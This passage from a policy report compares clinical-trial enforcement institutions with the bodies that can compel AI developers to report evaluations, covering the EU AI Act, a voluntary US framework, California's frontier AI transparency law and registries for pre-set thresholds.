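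*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. The collection is useful for finding precedents, but a company's promise to test its models does not show how well it reported the tests.

### Who can enforce the rules

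Three kinds of institution support clinical guidelines. Journals can refuse a paper until its authors supply missing information, although few require CONSORT-AI. Trial registries publicly record what researchers planned to measure, so readers can see whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering outcome. Device regulators can keep a product off the market.

For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent of a device regulator is the European Commission. From August 2026, the AI Act lets it demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the maker of a medical device, a model developer doesn't need approval before release.

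The US federal government relies on cooperation. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document or disclose the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework has any rules on scope.

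California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 goes further, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

| Who is behind the rules | What they can compel |
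|---|---|
| STREAM's authors | Nothing, though they can publish companies' scores |
| NIST | Nothing, because its guidance is voluntary |
| White House | Nothing under its testing framework, which is voluntary |
| European Commission | Information, access for its own evaluations, restriction or withdrawal of a model, and fines |
| California's attorney general | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |

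California's ban on misleading statements is the only rule here that applies to the wording of a conclusion. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerated its model's skill at coding or diagnosis would not break it. The good-faith exception would also protect many exaggerated claims, since authors often believe them.

Machine learning has only a partial counterpart to the medical journals that can require authors to follow reporting guidelines. Conferences can set conditions for papers that introduce benchmarks, and some already use checklists, but a company can publish a system card on its own website without anyone else's approval.

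General-purpose models appear to have no counterpart to a clinical trial registry. STREAM gives developers full credit on criterion 6(ii) only if they state whether they registered their interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A public registry would let readers check whether a company had changed its threshold after seeing the score. The EU's AI Office could make a similar check if companies sent it their thresholds before testing, but readers would have to trust the result unless the office published it.
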